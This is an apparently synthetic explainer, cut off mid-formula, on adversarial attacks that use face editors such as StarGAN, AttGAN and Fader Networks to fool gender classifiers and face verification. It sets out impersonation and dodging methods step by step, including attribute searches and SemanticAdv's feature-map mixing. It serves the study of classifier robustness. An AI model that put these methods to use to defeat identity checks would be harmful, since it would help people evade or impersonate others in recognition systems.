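# Adversarial attacks through attribute-conditioned face editors: StarGAN, AttGAN and Fader Networks

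## Face editors, face recognition and pixel-bounded attacks

An attribute-conditioned face editor is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and a list of properties, such as glasses, blond hair or old age, and returns the same face with those properties. The best-known early editors date from 2017 and were built for ordinary picture editing. Within two years, other researchers had used them to attack networks that recognise faces or predict a person's gender. The attacker adjusts the editor's settings until the target network gives the wrong answer about the edited picture. Earlier attacks on image classifiers mostly changed every pixel a little and kept the change under a fixed limit. The success of the two approaches is hard to compare because they do not share a measure of how much the attacker may change.

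### Attributes and the CelebA dataset

A face attribute is a visible property that an annotator can mark as present or absent. The editors learned their attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that Liu, Luo and colleagues assembled for *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) and had labelled by a professional company. It contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. Each image has forty yes/no labels, such as eyeglasses, bangs, pointy nose, male and young. An image's attribute vector is its list of labels written as ones and zeros.

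People apply some of these labels much more consistently than others. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. They disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images and about pointy noses on 490, roughly what coin flips would give. The annotators also agreed that about 43% of 500 sampled faces labelled bald in the dataset were not bald. An editor trained on such labels can control glasses reliably, but its control over nose shape is vague.

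Networks that predict attributes also agree with the labels more often on some attributes than others. The classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on CelebA agreed 99% of the time on eyeglasses, 98% on male, 87% on young and 72% on pointy nose. Attacks on attribute classifiers usually target gender and age. The two annotators in the audit disagreed about "male" on 23 images and about "young" on 169, so when an attack makes an age classifier "wrong", the right answer may already have been debatable.

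### Three editors from 2017

An editor of this kind usually has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder, a stack of convolutional layers, compresses the photograph into a block of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder expands the code back into a photograph. Each layer computes feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a pattern occurs in the image. The attribute vector has to be added somewhere between the input photograph and the output.

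It is hard to get the network to use the attribute vector. No large dataset shows the same person in the same pose with and without a beard, so there are no correct edits to train on. The network can only learn by reconstructing each face from its latent code and its existing label, such as "glasses". But the latent code already contains the glasses, so the decoder can reproduce them without using the label. If it does, changing the label has no effect.

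Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, closed off this shortcut by removing the attributes from the latent code. During training an extra network, the discriminator, predicts the attributes from the code alone, and the encoder learns to produce codes on which those predictions fail. For a photograph $x$ with attributes $y$, encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, training minimises

$$\|D(E(x),y)-x\|_2^2-\lambda_E\log P(1-y\mid E(x)),$$

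where $P$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the opposite attributes. The first term rewards a faithful copy. The second rewards a code that points the discriminator to the wrong label. Once the code holds no trace of glasses, the decoder can rebuild the picture only with the help of the label, and a changed label changes the face.

The attributes enter at every layer of the decoder. Each is encoded as a pair of numbers, [1,0] or [0,1], which the network adds to the layer's input as constant channels, or grids filled with a single value. Setting the weight $\lambda_E$ too high blurs the pictures, and setting it too low leaves the controls weak. Lample and colleagues raised it from zero to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps. The results were good for the time, but human raters took only 45.3% of the pictures with glasses added or removed for real photographs, compared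 with 88.6% of the actual photographs.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), in *AttGAN*, objected that scrubbing the latent code throws away information the decoder needs, and blamed it for the blur. Their editor leaves the code alone. The attributes again enter at the decoder, and three training objectives do the rest:

- An attribute classifier, trained on real photographs, has to find the requested attributes in the edited picture.
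- When the request is simply the face's own attributes, the output has to match the original photograph pixel by pixel.
- A discriminator that separates real photographs from generated ones has to find the edited picture realistic.

None of these compares an edited face with its original. He et al. suggest that the untouched details are preserved because the same encoder and decoder both reconstruct and edit faces, so the ability to reconstruct a face carries over to editing it. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact.

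In a control experiment, He and colleagues trained AttGAN without its realism objective but kept the attribute classifier. The network returned its input nearly unchanged, with some added noise, yet the classifier still detected the requested attributes. Because the classifier was the only test of the edit, the easiest solution was to fool it. He and colleagues remark that this kind of training resembles an adversarial attack.

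StarGAN came out five days before AttGAN, in November 2017. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, bring the attributes in at the very start. The network spreads each attribute value over a grid the size of the photograph and stacks these grids on the red, green and blue channels, so that with five attributes the first layer reads eight channels where it would otherwise read three. Two layers then shrink the image, six blocks process it at reduced size, and two layers enlarge it again. As in AttGAN, one objective rewards realism and another rewards the requested attributes. To protect the rest of the face, StarGAN makes a round trip: it edits the photograph $x$ to the new attributes $c$, edits the result back to the old attributes $c'$, and pays a penalty for any difference from the start,

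$$\|x-G(G(x,c),c')\|_1,$$

where $G$ is the whole editor. Anything the first edit destroys, such as the shape of the jaw, the second cannot easily restore.

Where the attributes enter the network also matters to an attacker. In StarGAN every feature map depends on them, whereas in Fader Networks and AttGAN only the decoder's feature maps do. The attack in *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) mixes StarGAN's internal feature maps for the old and new attributes.

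### From switches to sliders

All three editors were trained on attribute values of 0 and 1, but their arithmetic also works for fractional values. A convolution multiplies the value in an attribute channel by a weight and adds the product to the next layer, whether the value is 0.4 or 1. Because the layers are continuous functions, a small change in an attribute value produces a small change in the image.

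Training constrains only the endpoints, so continuity alone does not guarantee that the picture at 0.4 is a believable face. In practice, it tends to look right. He and colleagues report smooth, natural transitions in AttGAN for values between 0 and 1, and Lample and colleagues named Fader Networks after the faders on a mixing desk because attributes can be varied in the same gradual way. Values beyond the endpoints extrapolate from the training labels, so setting "glasses" to 2 may produce heavy frames or a smear. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi and colleagues present an attack that searches over these values directly. They limit the values to between −3 and 3 in Fader Networks and between −1 and 1 in AttGAN to keep the images valid.

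Continuity also makes the sliders useful for an attack. If the editor and the target network are both differentiable, an attacker can compute how a small change in each slider would affect the target's output, then adjust all the sliders together to push the target toward an error.

Newer methods have replaced these editors. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) notes that StarGAN makes only local changes and produces only one version of each edit. Its successor, StarGAN v2, replaced the labels with style codes that allow many versions. By 2026, most new face editing uses diffusion models and their relatives, which form an image by removing noise in steps. They usually take a written instruction instead of the fixed list of attributes that the 2017 editors used.

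### Attribute classifiers and face verification

Attackers have used these editors mainly against attribute classifiers and face verification systems, though Qiu and colleagues also attacked networks that locate facial landmarks such as the eyes and mouth. An attribute classifier is the simplest target. It computes a score for each possible answer (male or female, young or old) and returns the answer with the highest score. An attack succeeds when it gives a different answer the highest score.

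Face verification decides whether two photographs show the same person. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, by Kilany and Mahfouz, describes a typical system, which finds the face in each picture, aligns it to a standard position, extracts a vector of features called an embedding, and compares the two embeddings. Much later work followed the approach of *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), in which a network turns a face into 128 numbers, scaled so that every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1. The network learns from triplets made up of two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. Training pulls the matching pair together until the squared distance between them is smaller, by a set margin, than the squared distance to the stranger.

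The system then needs a threshold. Pairs closer than the threshold count as the same person. A generous threshold accepts more bad photographs of the right person, and also more strangers. The false positive rate (FPR) measures the second effect. At threshold $d$,

$$\text{FPR}(d)=\frac{\text{pairs of different people at distance } d \text{ or less}}{\text{all pairs of different people}}.$$

Schroff and colleagues call the same quantity the false accept rate.

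Qiu and colleagues report that one of the networks they attack wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000 at a distance threshold of 1.24, and one in 10,000 at 0.60. Suppose an attacker edits a photograph of herself until its embedding lies 0.9 from that of another woman. The network accepts the edited photograph as that woman at a threshold of 1.24 but rejects it at 0.60. Any success rate in this field therefore depends on both the generation threshold, which the attacker aimed to get below, and the test threshold, which the system applied. Distances from different networks are also not interchangeable. Schroff and colleagues illustrate their system with a threshold of 1.1, but that is a squared distance in a different embedding, so it can't be used to judge how strict 1.24 is.

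An attacker may attempt either impersonation or dodging against such a system. Impersonation means being accepted as a particular other person, which requires the distance to that person's embedding to fall below the threshold. Dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, means not being recognised as oneself, so the distance to one's own stored photograph must rise above the threshold. Dodging is generally easier, since many directions lead away from a point and few lead towards one chosen point. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, so adjusting it cannot defend against both. The distinction disappears with a two-way attribute classifier, because there is only one wrong answer.

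### Attacks that change pixels

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define adversarial examples as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that cause a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. They explain why such inputs exist using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon mn$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. A colour photograph of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 input values. With weights averaging 0.01 in size and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, a change too small to see, the sum grows by about 2.6. Deep networks are not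 linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

An attacker with full (white-box) access to the target model knows its weights and can compute gradients through it, which show how the output responds to each pixel. An attacker without that access can build the picture against another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Transfer happens often enough to be a practical threat. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models with different designs, trained on different data, frequently misclassify the same adversarial examples.

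Four pixel-bounded attacks are the usual baselines. In each, $x$ is the original image and $J$ is the loss that the target model was trained to minimize. For attacks on face verification, the attacker replaces $J$ with the distance between embeddings.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, keeps only the sign for each pixel and moves every pixel by the same amount:

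$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, so the perturbation is bounded in the $L_\infty$, or maximum, norm. Its weakness is that it uses one gradient for the whole step, though the gradient may change along the way.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as starting from a random point near the original image and, after each step, clipping any pixel that exceeds the allowed change back to the limit. PGD enforces this limit as strictly as FGSM does, but finds much more effective perturbations within it.

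The momentum method, MI-FGSM, also takes many steps, each following a running average of past gradients. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced it to improve transfer, because plain iterative attacks fit one model closely and tend to fail on others. Averaging the gradients reduces this overfitting. With $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$, the total change cannot exceed $\epsilon$, so this bound is also hard.

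The Carlini-Wagner attack has no cap. In its most common form it looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta).$$

The first term is the squared size of the change over the whole image. The second falls as the score of the attacker's chosen class rises relative to all the others, and stops falling once that class leads by a margin the attacker has set. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Large changes are therefore penalized but not ruled out. The version for the maximum norm, which *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives, is similar but penalizes only the part of each pixel's change that exceeds a threshold.

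The success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack is not directly comparable with those of FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, which limit the change to the image in advance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared attacks on a classifier of small colour photographs, with the attacker aiming for a chosen wrong class of average difficulty. FGSM reached that class in 51% of cases, while its iterative version and the Carlini-Wagner attack both reached it in 100%. Carlini-Wagner can change the image as much as it needs to, so a rate close to 100% is expected, and the size of the change, on average 0.33 in the $L_2$ norm, is more informative. For the bounded methods, the success rate is the main result. Studies of face attacks often group Carlini-Wagner with these methods, which is reasonable because its changes are small in practice.

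### Why a pixel bound does not describe a pair of glasses

A bound on pixel change is meant to ensure that a person looking at the picture would still give the original answer. This works well when the bound is small, because a picture still shows the same face if no pixel changes by more than 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Adding glasses can change pixels far more than a pixel-bounded attack allows, though nobody would mistake the wearer for someone else. Where a dark frame crosses pale skin, a pixel may drop from 200 to 30, a change of 170 levels, or two thirds of the full range. The maximum norm measures only the largest change, so this edit is more than twenty times the bound of 8. Raising the bound enough to allow glasses would make it worthless, because a bound of half the range is already enough to turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle. The $L_2$ norm, which combines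 the changes over the whole image, does little better. If the frames cover 3% of a 112-by-112 picture and change it by that much, the $L_2$ norm is about 22 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, while an attack that uses the full 8 levels on every pixel reaches only 6.

Researchers call adversarial pictures of this sort unrestricted because the size of the change has no limit, although the picture must remain realistic. The editor replaces much of the restriction that a pixel bound would impose, because the attacker can produce only faces that the editor can generate. Realism is a weaker guarantee, though, because a realistic edit can change the correct answer. If the attacker moves the "gender" slider and a gender classifier changes its output, the new output may be correct. If an edit alters the nose and jaw until a verification system accepts the face as somebody else's, the face may look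 like somebody else's to a human too. A small pixel bound rules out such changes in advance, but after an attribute edit somebody has to look at the picture and check.

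## Searching over attribute values

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi and colleagues turn a face editor into an attack by letting the attacker change only the attribute vector. The photograph and the weights of both the editor and the target classifier stay fixed. The attacker therefore controls only a few numbers, at most six in the face experiments, and succeeds if some setting of them produces a face that the classifier gets wrong.

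Other researchers had already attacked face classifiers with generative networks. Joshi and colleagues mention one group that trained a network to draw adversarial eyeglasses, and another that searched for adversarial faces among those a network generates from scratch. Their own attack starts from a given photograph and can use an editor that others trained for ordinary photo editing.

### The search, step by step

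The attacker needs full access to the target classifier, because the search follows gradients through it. Let $x$ be the photograph, $a$ the attribute vector, $G$ the attribute-conditioned generator (the editor) and $f(x')_t$ the score that the classifier gives to class $t$ for the edited picture $x'$. The search runs as follows:

1. Give $x$ and the current $a$ to the generator, which returns $x'=G(x,a)$.
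2. Give $x'$ to the classifier and compute a loss from its scores.
3. Send the gradient of the loss back through the classifier to the pixels of $x'$, and from there through the generator to $a$.
4. Change $a$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and make a new $x'$ from the original photograph.
5. Stop if the classifier's answer has changed or the steps have run out. Otherwise, go round again.

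The editor generates every trial image from the original photograph, so edits do not accumulate, even over a hundred steps. The test for success compares the classifier's prediction for $x'$ with its prediction for $x$ and involves no human judgement.

The loss is a variant of the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack. If $i$ is the original answer, it is

$$L(a)=\max\Bigl(0,\;f(x')_i-\max_{t\neq i}f(x')_t\Bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad x'=G(x,a).$$

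The difference inside the brackets is the original answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers. The loss falls as this difference shrinks and reaches zero when the two scores are equal. Joshi and colleagues print the scores in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because their version is zero as long as the original answer is ahead. Their algorithm stops when the loss is zero, so it would stop before achieving anything.

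Unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack, this one does not penalize the size of the change. Within the allowed range, a setting that turns a face into a caricature is penalized no more than one that barely alters it. The loss also has no safety margin, so the search stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, and the final image will often lie just past the decision boundary.

The third step is where this attack differs most from a pixel attack. For attribute $j$, the chain rule gives

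$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}=\sum_p\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}\cdot\frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial a_j},$$

where $p$ runs over all the pixel values. Joshi and colleagues use colour pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so there are 196,608 of them. The first factor is how the loss responds to a pixel, which is what FGSM and PGD work from. The second is how that pixel responds to the slider. A pixel attack can follow each of the 196,608 derivatives separately, whereas here they collapse into one number per slider. If the classifier has a weakness that no slider can reach, this search can't exploit it.

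The attacker doesn't have to project the image back within a limit on pixel change after every step, as PGD does. Any values in $a$ give an image the generator can produce, so Joshi and colleagues describe the generator as a projection onto the set of meaningful edits. This is only approximately true. They also show single-attribute edits with severe artefacts that the classifier still labelled correctly, so the search can degrade the image without fooling the classifier.

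Joshi and colleagues use Adam for the update in step 4, with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam is an optimiser that scales each update by the recent size of the gradient. They also tried plain stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp, another adaptive method, but Adam succeeded most often and gave sharper pictures.

### Encoding the attributes and limiting their range

The search uses one number per attribute, but a Fader Network takes two. Joshi and colleagues put a fixed layer in front of the generator that converts each value $a$ into the pair $(1-a,\,a)$. A value of 0 becomes (1, 0), meaning "absent", and 1 becomes (0, 1), meaning "present". Gradients pass through this layer easily because raising $a$ by some amount raises the second entry and lowers the first by that same amount.

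The same layer keeps $a$ between −3 and 3. At the upper limit the pair is (−2, 3), and at the lower limit it is (4, −3). The two training values, 0 and 1, span only one unit of this six-unit range, so the other five sixths is extrapolation.

How much that distorts a face depends on the attribute. The instructions for the official Fader Networks code, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, recommend values above 1 to make some edits visible. They suggest 2 for eyeglasses and gender, but 10 for age and narrow eyes, and the sample command for pointy noses also uses 10. A limit of 3 is therefore above the suggested value for glasses but well below it for age. Vague labels may partly explain the difference, since CelebA labels pointy noses inconsistently and a generator trained on those labels is less likely to associate the attribute with a strong visual change.

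AttGAN takes a single number per attribute, so it needs no pairs. The pretrained version in the attack has thirteen attributes, of which the attacker uses five or six. Joshi and colleagues mask the rest, which keeps them at the original photograph's values, and hold the active ones between −1 and 1. Because the training labels are 0 and 1, values below 0 are extrapolation. AttGAN's sliders have no standard range. The sample command in *A PyTorch implementation of AttGAN* runs from −1 to 1, and the one in *AttGAN Tensorflow* from −2 to 2.

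The mask also helps keep the attack valid. Gender is one of AttGAN's thirteen attributes, and moving its slider could change the face so that a gender classifier's new answer is correct. Masking gender prevents the most direct form of this problem but not every indirect one. The moustache slider remains active, and a face with a new moustache may look male to people too. He et al. found that two rival editors turned women into men when used to add a moustache, whereas AttGAN kept the rest of the face recognisably female.

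### A worked example

Suppose the attacker has one slider, and the classifier's margin in favour of the original answer is $2-1.5a$. The photograph starts at $a=0$ with a margin of 2. The loss equals the margin until it reaches zero, and its gradient is −1.5 throughout, so the attacker should increase $a$. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.2, each step adds $0.2\times1.5=0.3$:

| Step | Attribute value $a$ | Margin |
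|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

The answer changes where $2-1.5a=0$, at $a\approx1.33$, and the fifth step passes this point. Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 would take 134 steps to pass it, because when the gradient is constant, Adam moves the slider by 0.01 per step regardless of the gradient's size.

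The answer flips only outside the training range. At $a=1$, the strongest setting used in training, the original answer still leads by 0.5. An attacker limited to values between 0 and 1 would fail on this photograph, while one allowed to go up to 3 would succeed well before reaching that limit. The success rate of this kind of attack therefore depends on the permitted range, much as PGD's success rate depends on $\epsilon$. The two limits are in different units, though. A range of −3 to 3 limits how far the slider moves, but the generator determines how many pixels change and by how much.

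A second slider can bring the attack back inside the training range. If the margin is $2-1.5a-0.9b$, Adam moves both sliders at the same pace and the classifier's answer flips on step 84, with both at 0.84. Either slider alone would have to go past 1 to flip it. More sliders give the attacker more ways to reduce the margin, and Joshi and colleagues also derive an error bound for a simplified classifier that depends on the number of sliders.

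Because the generator and the classifier are both nonlinear, the margin may fall at first as an attribute value changes, then level off or rise again. A search that follows the local slope can therefore get stuck at a setting where every small change increases the margin.

### Four versions of the attack

Joshi and colleagues built the attack in four ways. Against a gender classifier, they gave it these sliders:

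| Version | Sliders |
|---|---|
| Single-attribute Fader Network | Eyeglasses, age or nose shape |
| Multi-attribute Fader Network | Eyeglasses, chubbiness and pale skin; age, chubbiness and pale skin; or eyeglasses, age and smiling |
| Cascade of single-attribute Fader Networks | Eyeglasses, age and nose shape; or age, nose shape and eye shape |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache and hair colour, with or without eyebrows |

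When the target was an age classifier, gender took the place of age among the sliders of the Fader Network versions.

The single-attribute version is the simplest and the easiest to interpret. It uses the networks that Lample and colleagues released, and any error it causes can be traced to one slider. If moving the glasses slider changes the classifier's output from "female" to "male", the classifier has presumably learned to associate glasses with men, unless the edit also changed something else. But a single slider gives the attacker only one path through the space of possible pictures, and the attack fails if that path never crosses the classifier's boundary.

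A multi-attribute Fader Network can vary several attributes at once, but it is hard to train. It has to remove every attribute from its latent code, and facial attributes do not separate cleanly. Age shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face, so the network must learn which of those changes belong to the age slider and which to the others. Joshi et al. needed deeper and wider networks for this version, and unless they tuned the settings carefully, training ended in mode collapse, in which a network produces only a narrow range of outputs. They suspect that the entangled attributes caused this, though they did not test it separately. When He et al. compared AttGAN with Fader Networks, training one Fader Network on many attributes produced blurry images, so they trained a separate network for each attribute.

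The cascade avoids that training problem by chaining ready-made networks together. With three of them, the edited picture is

$$x'=G_3(G_2(G_1(x,a_1),a_2),a_3).$$

The attacker still adjusts all three values together, because the gradient runs back through the whole chain. Each network handles one attribute, so none has to separate glasses from age. But Joshi and colleagues found the final pictures less sharp than those of the other Fader versions, and put this down to errors that build up from one reconstruction to the next. Each network after the first encodes the imperfect output of the one before it. According to Lample and colleagues, a Fader Network compresses a picture to 512 grids of 2 by 2, or 2,048 numbers, about one for every 96 values in the original, and the decoder has to fill in whatever is lost. Even after one pass without any edit, human raters in the glasses part of their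 study took only 78.8% of the copies for real photographs, about ten points below the figure for actual photographs.

The blur also makes the results harder to interpret. A classifier may get a cascaded picture wrong because of the changed attributes or because of the blur. Running the cascade with every slider at its original value would separate the two effects.

AttGAN gives the attacker the most sliders and the sharpest pictures. Joshi and colleagues found its reconstructions more stable than those of Fader Networks, so they could vary five or six attributes at once. Its sliders may allow less change to the face, since they have a range of 2 and those of the Fader versions have a range of 6, although one unit may not produce the same visible change in both networks. Against the gender classifier, the AttGAN version was less successful than most of the Fader versions, so having more sliders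 does not guarantee a stronger attack when the generators differ.

The method also works on images other than faces. Joshi and colleagues trained AttGAN on street scenes labelled by time of day, and changed the lighting until a classifier misclassified cars as trucks or traffic signs. Later work searches over many more variables. Shamshad and colleagues, in *Evading Forensic Classifiers with Attribute-Conditioned Adversarial Faces* (2023), search the latent codes of StyleGAN, a more powerful face generator, for synthetic faces that a fake-image detector fails to flag. The attacker specifies the attributes with a text prompt or a reference picture.

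### Random settings as a baseline

To test whether gradient search beats random guessing, Joshi and colleagues borrow a method that Engstrom and colleagues had used with rotated and shifted images. They draw ten attribute settings at random, make an edited face from each, and keep the one with the highest classifier loss on the correct answer. With a two-way classifier, this method succeeds if any of the ten faces is misclassified, because a misclassified face always has a higher loss than a correctly classified one.

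Guessing needs only the classifier's scores and no gradients. Ten guesses take ten passes through the two networks, whereas the search in the worked example took more than a hundred passes in each direction. Guessing should become less effective as the number of sliders grows. In the one-slider example, the settings that fool the classifier run from 1.33 to 3, or 28% of the range from −3 to 3, so ten uniform draws would land there at least once 96% of the time. If there are six sliders and each has to be in the correct half of its range, one draw succeeds with probability 1 in 64, and ten draws succeed only about 15% of the time. A grid does no better, since ten levels for each of six sliders make a million combinations. A gradient search gets the slope for all six sliders from a single backward pass, which is the basis for Joshi and colleagues' claim that their method scales better than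 a grid.

Joshi and colleagues report that random guessing fooled the gender classifier far less often than the gradient search did, even in the single-attribute tests, where by this reasoning it should be hard to beat. Perhaps the settings that work usually occupy only a small part of the range, for instance near its ends. Or the random draws may have come from a narrower range than the search was free to explore, which would bias the comparison toward the gradient method. Random guessing did better in one of the AttGAN tests. The gradient search can get stuck, so ten random guesses will sometimes beat it.

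The random baseline also helps test whether the generator's errors alone confuse the classifier, since every image in these attacks passes through a generator that never reproduces a face perfectly. Joshi and colleagues point out that the classifier still got most of the randomly edited faces right, and conclude that it tolerates these errors. This is reasonable evidence for the single-attribute networks, where random edits lowered accuracy only a little, but weaker evidence for the cascades, where the errors are larger.

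### One number in StarGAN

Qiu and colleagues tried a still more restricted search with StarGAN. The attacker first chooses a complete edit, such as adding glasses, which fixes an old attribute vector $c$ and a new one $c^{new}$. The only free variable is a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the two:

$$x'=G(x,c^*),\qquad c^*=\alpha c+(1-\alpha)c^{new}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the generator receives the old attributes and should return the original face. At $\alpha=0$ it makes the full edit.

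Suppose the attribute vector lists glasses, black hair and blond hair, in that order. A woman with black hair and no glasses has the vector (0, 1, 0), and the same woman with blond hair and glasses has (1, 0, 1). With $\alpha=0.4$, the mixture is (0.6, 0.4, 0.6). Changing $\alpha$ moves all the values together along a straight line, so the attacker cannot combine full glasses with slightly blond hair. In their main experiments, Qiu and colleagues change one attribute at a time, so the mixture only varies that attribute between absent and present.

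This slider stays between the two training labels. Implausible faces are therefore less likely than with values up to 3, but the attacker can't change the attribute as much. In the worked example, where the answer flips at 1.33, no value of $\alpha$ would succeed. Using gradients also has little benefit, since an attacker can try a hundred evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and miss almost nothing.

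Qiu and colleagues also had a harder task. They attempted impersonation in face verification, whereas Joshi and colleagues attacked binary classifiers, which have only one boundary to cross. Varying the glasses attribute moves a face's embedding along a short curve. There is no reason for that curve to pass near the embedding of a chosen stranger, and Qiu and colleagues found that it almost never did.

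## Interpolating feature maps inside the generator

In SemanticAdv, the main attack of Qiu and colleagues, the attacker still begins with an ordinary attribute edit, such as adding glasses. The attacker then sets how much of that edit reaches the final image, separately for each value in StarGAN's feature maps. At the loosest threshold, attackers with full access to the face-verification network succeeded on nearly every face this way, while mixing the attribute values had almost never worked.

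### Two runs of the encoder

Choi and colleagues trained StarGAN as a single network. For the attack, Qiu and colleagues split it into an encoder, $G_{enc}$, which is everything up to the point where the network starts to enlarge the image again, and a decoder, $G_{dec}$, which is the rest. The encoder turns a photograph of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 grids of 28 by 28, or about 400,000 numbers.

Let $x$ be the attacker's photograph, $c$ its attributes and $x^{tgt}$ a photograph of the person to impersonate. The attack runs as follows:

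1. Run the encoder on $x$ with the original attributes $c$, and keep the feature maps $A=G_{enc}(x,c)$.
2. Change one attribute, which gives $c^{new}$, and run the encoder on the same photograph again to get $B=G_{enc}(x,c^{new})$.
3. Mix the two sets of maps with a block of numbers $\beta$ that has the same shape as they do.
4. Decode the mixture into a picture $x^*$.
5. Give $x^*$ to the verification network and measure how far its embedding lies from the target person's.
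6. Send the gradient back through the verification network and the decoder to $\beta$, adjust $\beta$, and return to step 3.

The mixture in step 3 is

$$f^*=\beta\odot A+(1-\beta)\odot B,\qquad x^*=G_{dec}(f^*),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry and every entry of $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 1 everywhere, the decoder returns the original face, or StarGAN's attempt at it. If $\beta$ is 0 everywhere, it returns the full edit.

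The encoder runs only twice, since $A$ and $B$ stay fixed while $\beta$ changes. For entry $i$, the gradient in step 6 is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f^*_i}\,(A_i-B_i).$$

The second factor is the difference the attribute makes to that entry. Where this is zero, $\beta_i$ has no effect on the picture, so the attacker can use only the entries that the edit has changed. AttGAN's encoder does not take the attributes as input, so both runs would return the same maps, and an attacker would have to interpolate maps from a layer inside the decoder instead.

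For these experiments, Qiu and colleagues retrained StarGAN on aligned faces with 17 CelebA attributes, including blond hair, eyeglasses, rosy cheeks, smiling, bangs and pale skin. They chose attributes they regard as preserving identity and left out gender. They describe the set as mostly facial expression and hair colour, but it also includes "young" and "chubby", which can change a face much more than a smile does.

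### What separate mixing numbers add

A feature map with two entries shows why $\beta$ needs so many values. Suppose the encoder returns (1, 4) for the original attributes and (3, 0) for the same face with glasses. If one number $\beta$ applies to both entries, the mixture is $(3-2\beta,\;4\beta)$. As $\beta$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line from (3, 0) to (1, 4), passing through (2, 2) halfway.

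With a separate weight for each entry, the mixture is $(3-2\beta_1,\;4\beta_2)$. The first entry can now take any value from 1 to 3 and the second can independently take any value from 0 to 4, so the attacker can reach the whole rectangle. Setting $\beta=(0,1)$ gives (3, 4), which neither attribute setting produces, since its first entry comes from the face with glasses and its second from the face without.

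To see what this does for an attack, suppose that the decoder and the verification network together place the picture made from a map $(u,v)$ at distance $2.4-0.2(u+v)$ from the target person:

| Mixture | $\beta$ | Feature map | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attributes | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | 1.4 |
| Glasses | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Halfway along the line | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) | 1.6 |
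| Corner of the rectangle | (0, 1) | (3, 4) | 1.0 |

If the system accepts pairs closer than 1.24, no point on the line succeeds, because the closest is the unedited face, at 1.4, and adding glasses increases the distance. An attacker with two mixing numbers can succeed by leaving $\beta_2$ at 1 and lowering $\beta_1$ below 0.6, the value at which the distance reaches 1.24. If the system requires a distance below 0.60, the attack fails, because even the corner of the rectangle only reaches 1.0. The attacker would then have to try another attribute, which gives a different rectangle.

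With 400,000 entries, the rectangle becomes a box in as many dimensions, with the original face at one corner and the full edit at the opposite one. PGD also searches a box, but its box is centred on the original image and lets every pixel move up or down by up to the same amount. In SemanticAdv, each entry can only move from its original value towards its edited value, so its limit depends on how much StarGAN's edit changes that entry. The attack therefore limits changes to features but does not directly limit changes to pixels.

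The box only loosely confines a glasses edit to the area around the eyes. StarGAN fills a whole grid with the attribute's value, so editing the attribute changes the first layer's input at every position, including the chin. Choi and colleagues also use instance normalisation in the generator, which rescales each grid by its own average and spread, so a large change in one place slightly shifts the values everywhere else. Qiu and colleagues still found that the visible changes were concentrated in the regions associated with the attribute, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack spread its changes evenly over the picture.

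Realism is less assured, because StarGAN's training only checked pictures decoded from feature maps made with a single attribute vector, never from a mixture such as (3, 4). The decoder may still turn the mixture into a good face, since each entry has the value it takes in one of two ordinary pictures, but training doesn't guarantee that the combination works.

### The loss and the threshold $\kappa$

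The search minimises the sum of an adversarial loss and a smoothness penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second:

$$L=L_{adv}+\lambda L_{smooth}.$$

For impersonation the adversarial loss is

$$L_{adv}=\max\{\kappa,\;\Phi(x^*,x^{tgt})\},$$

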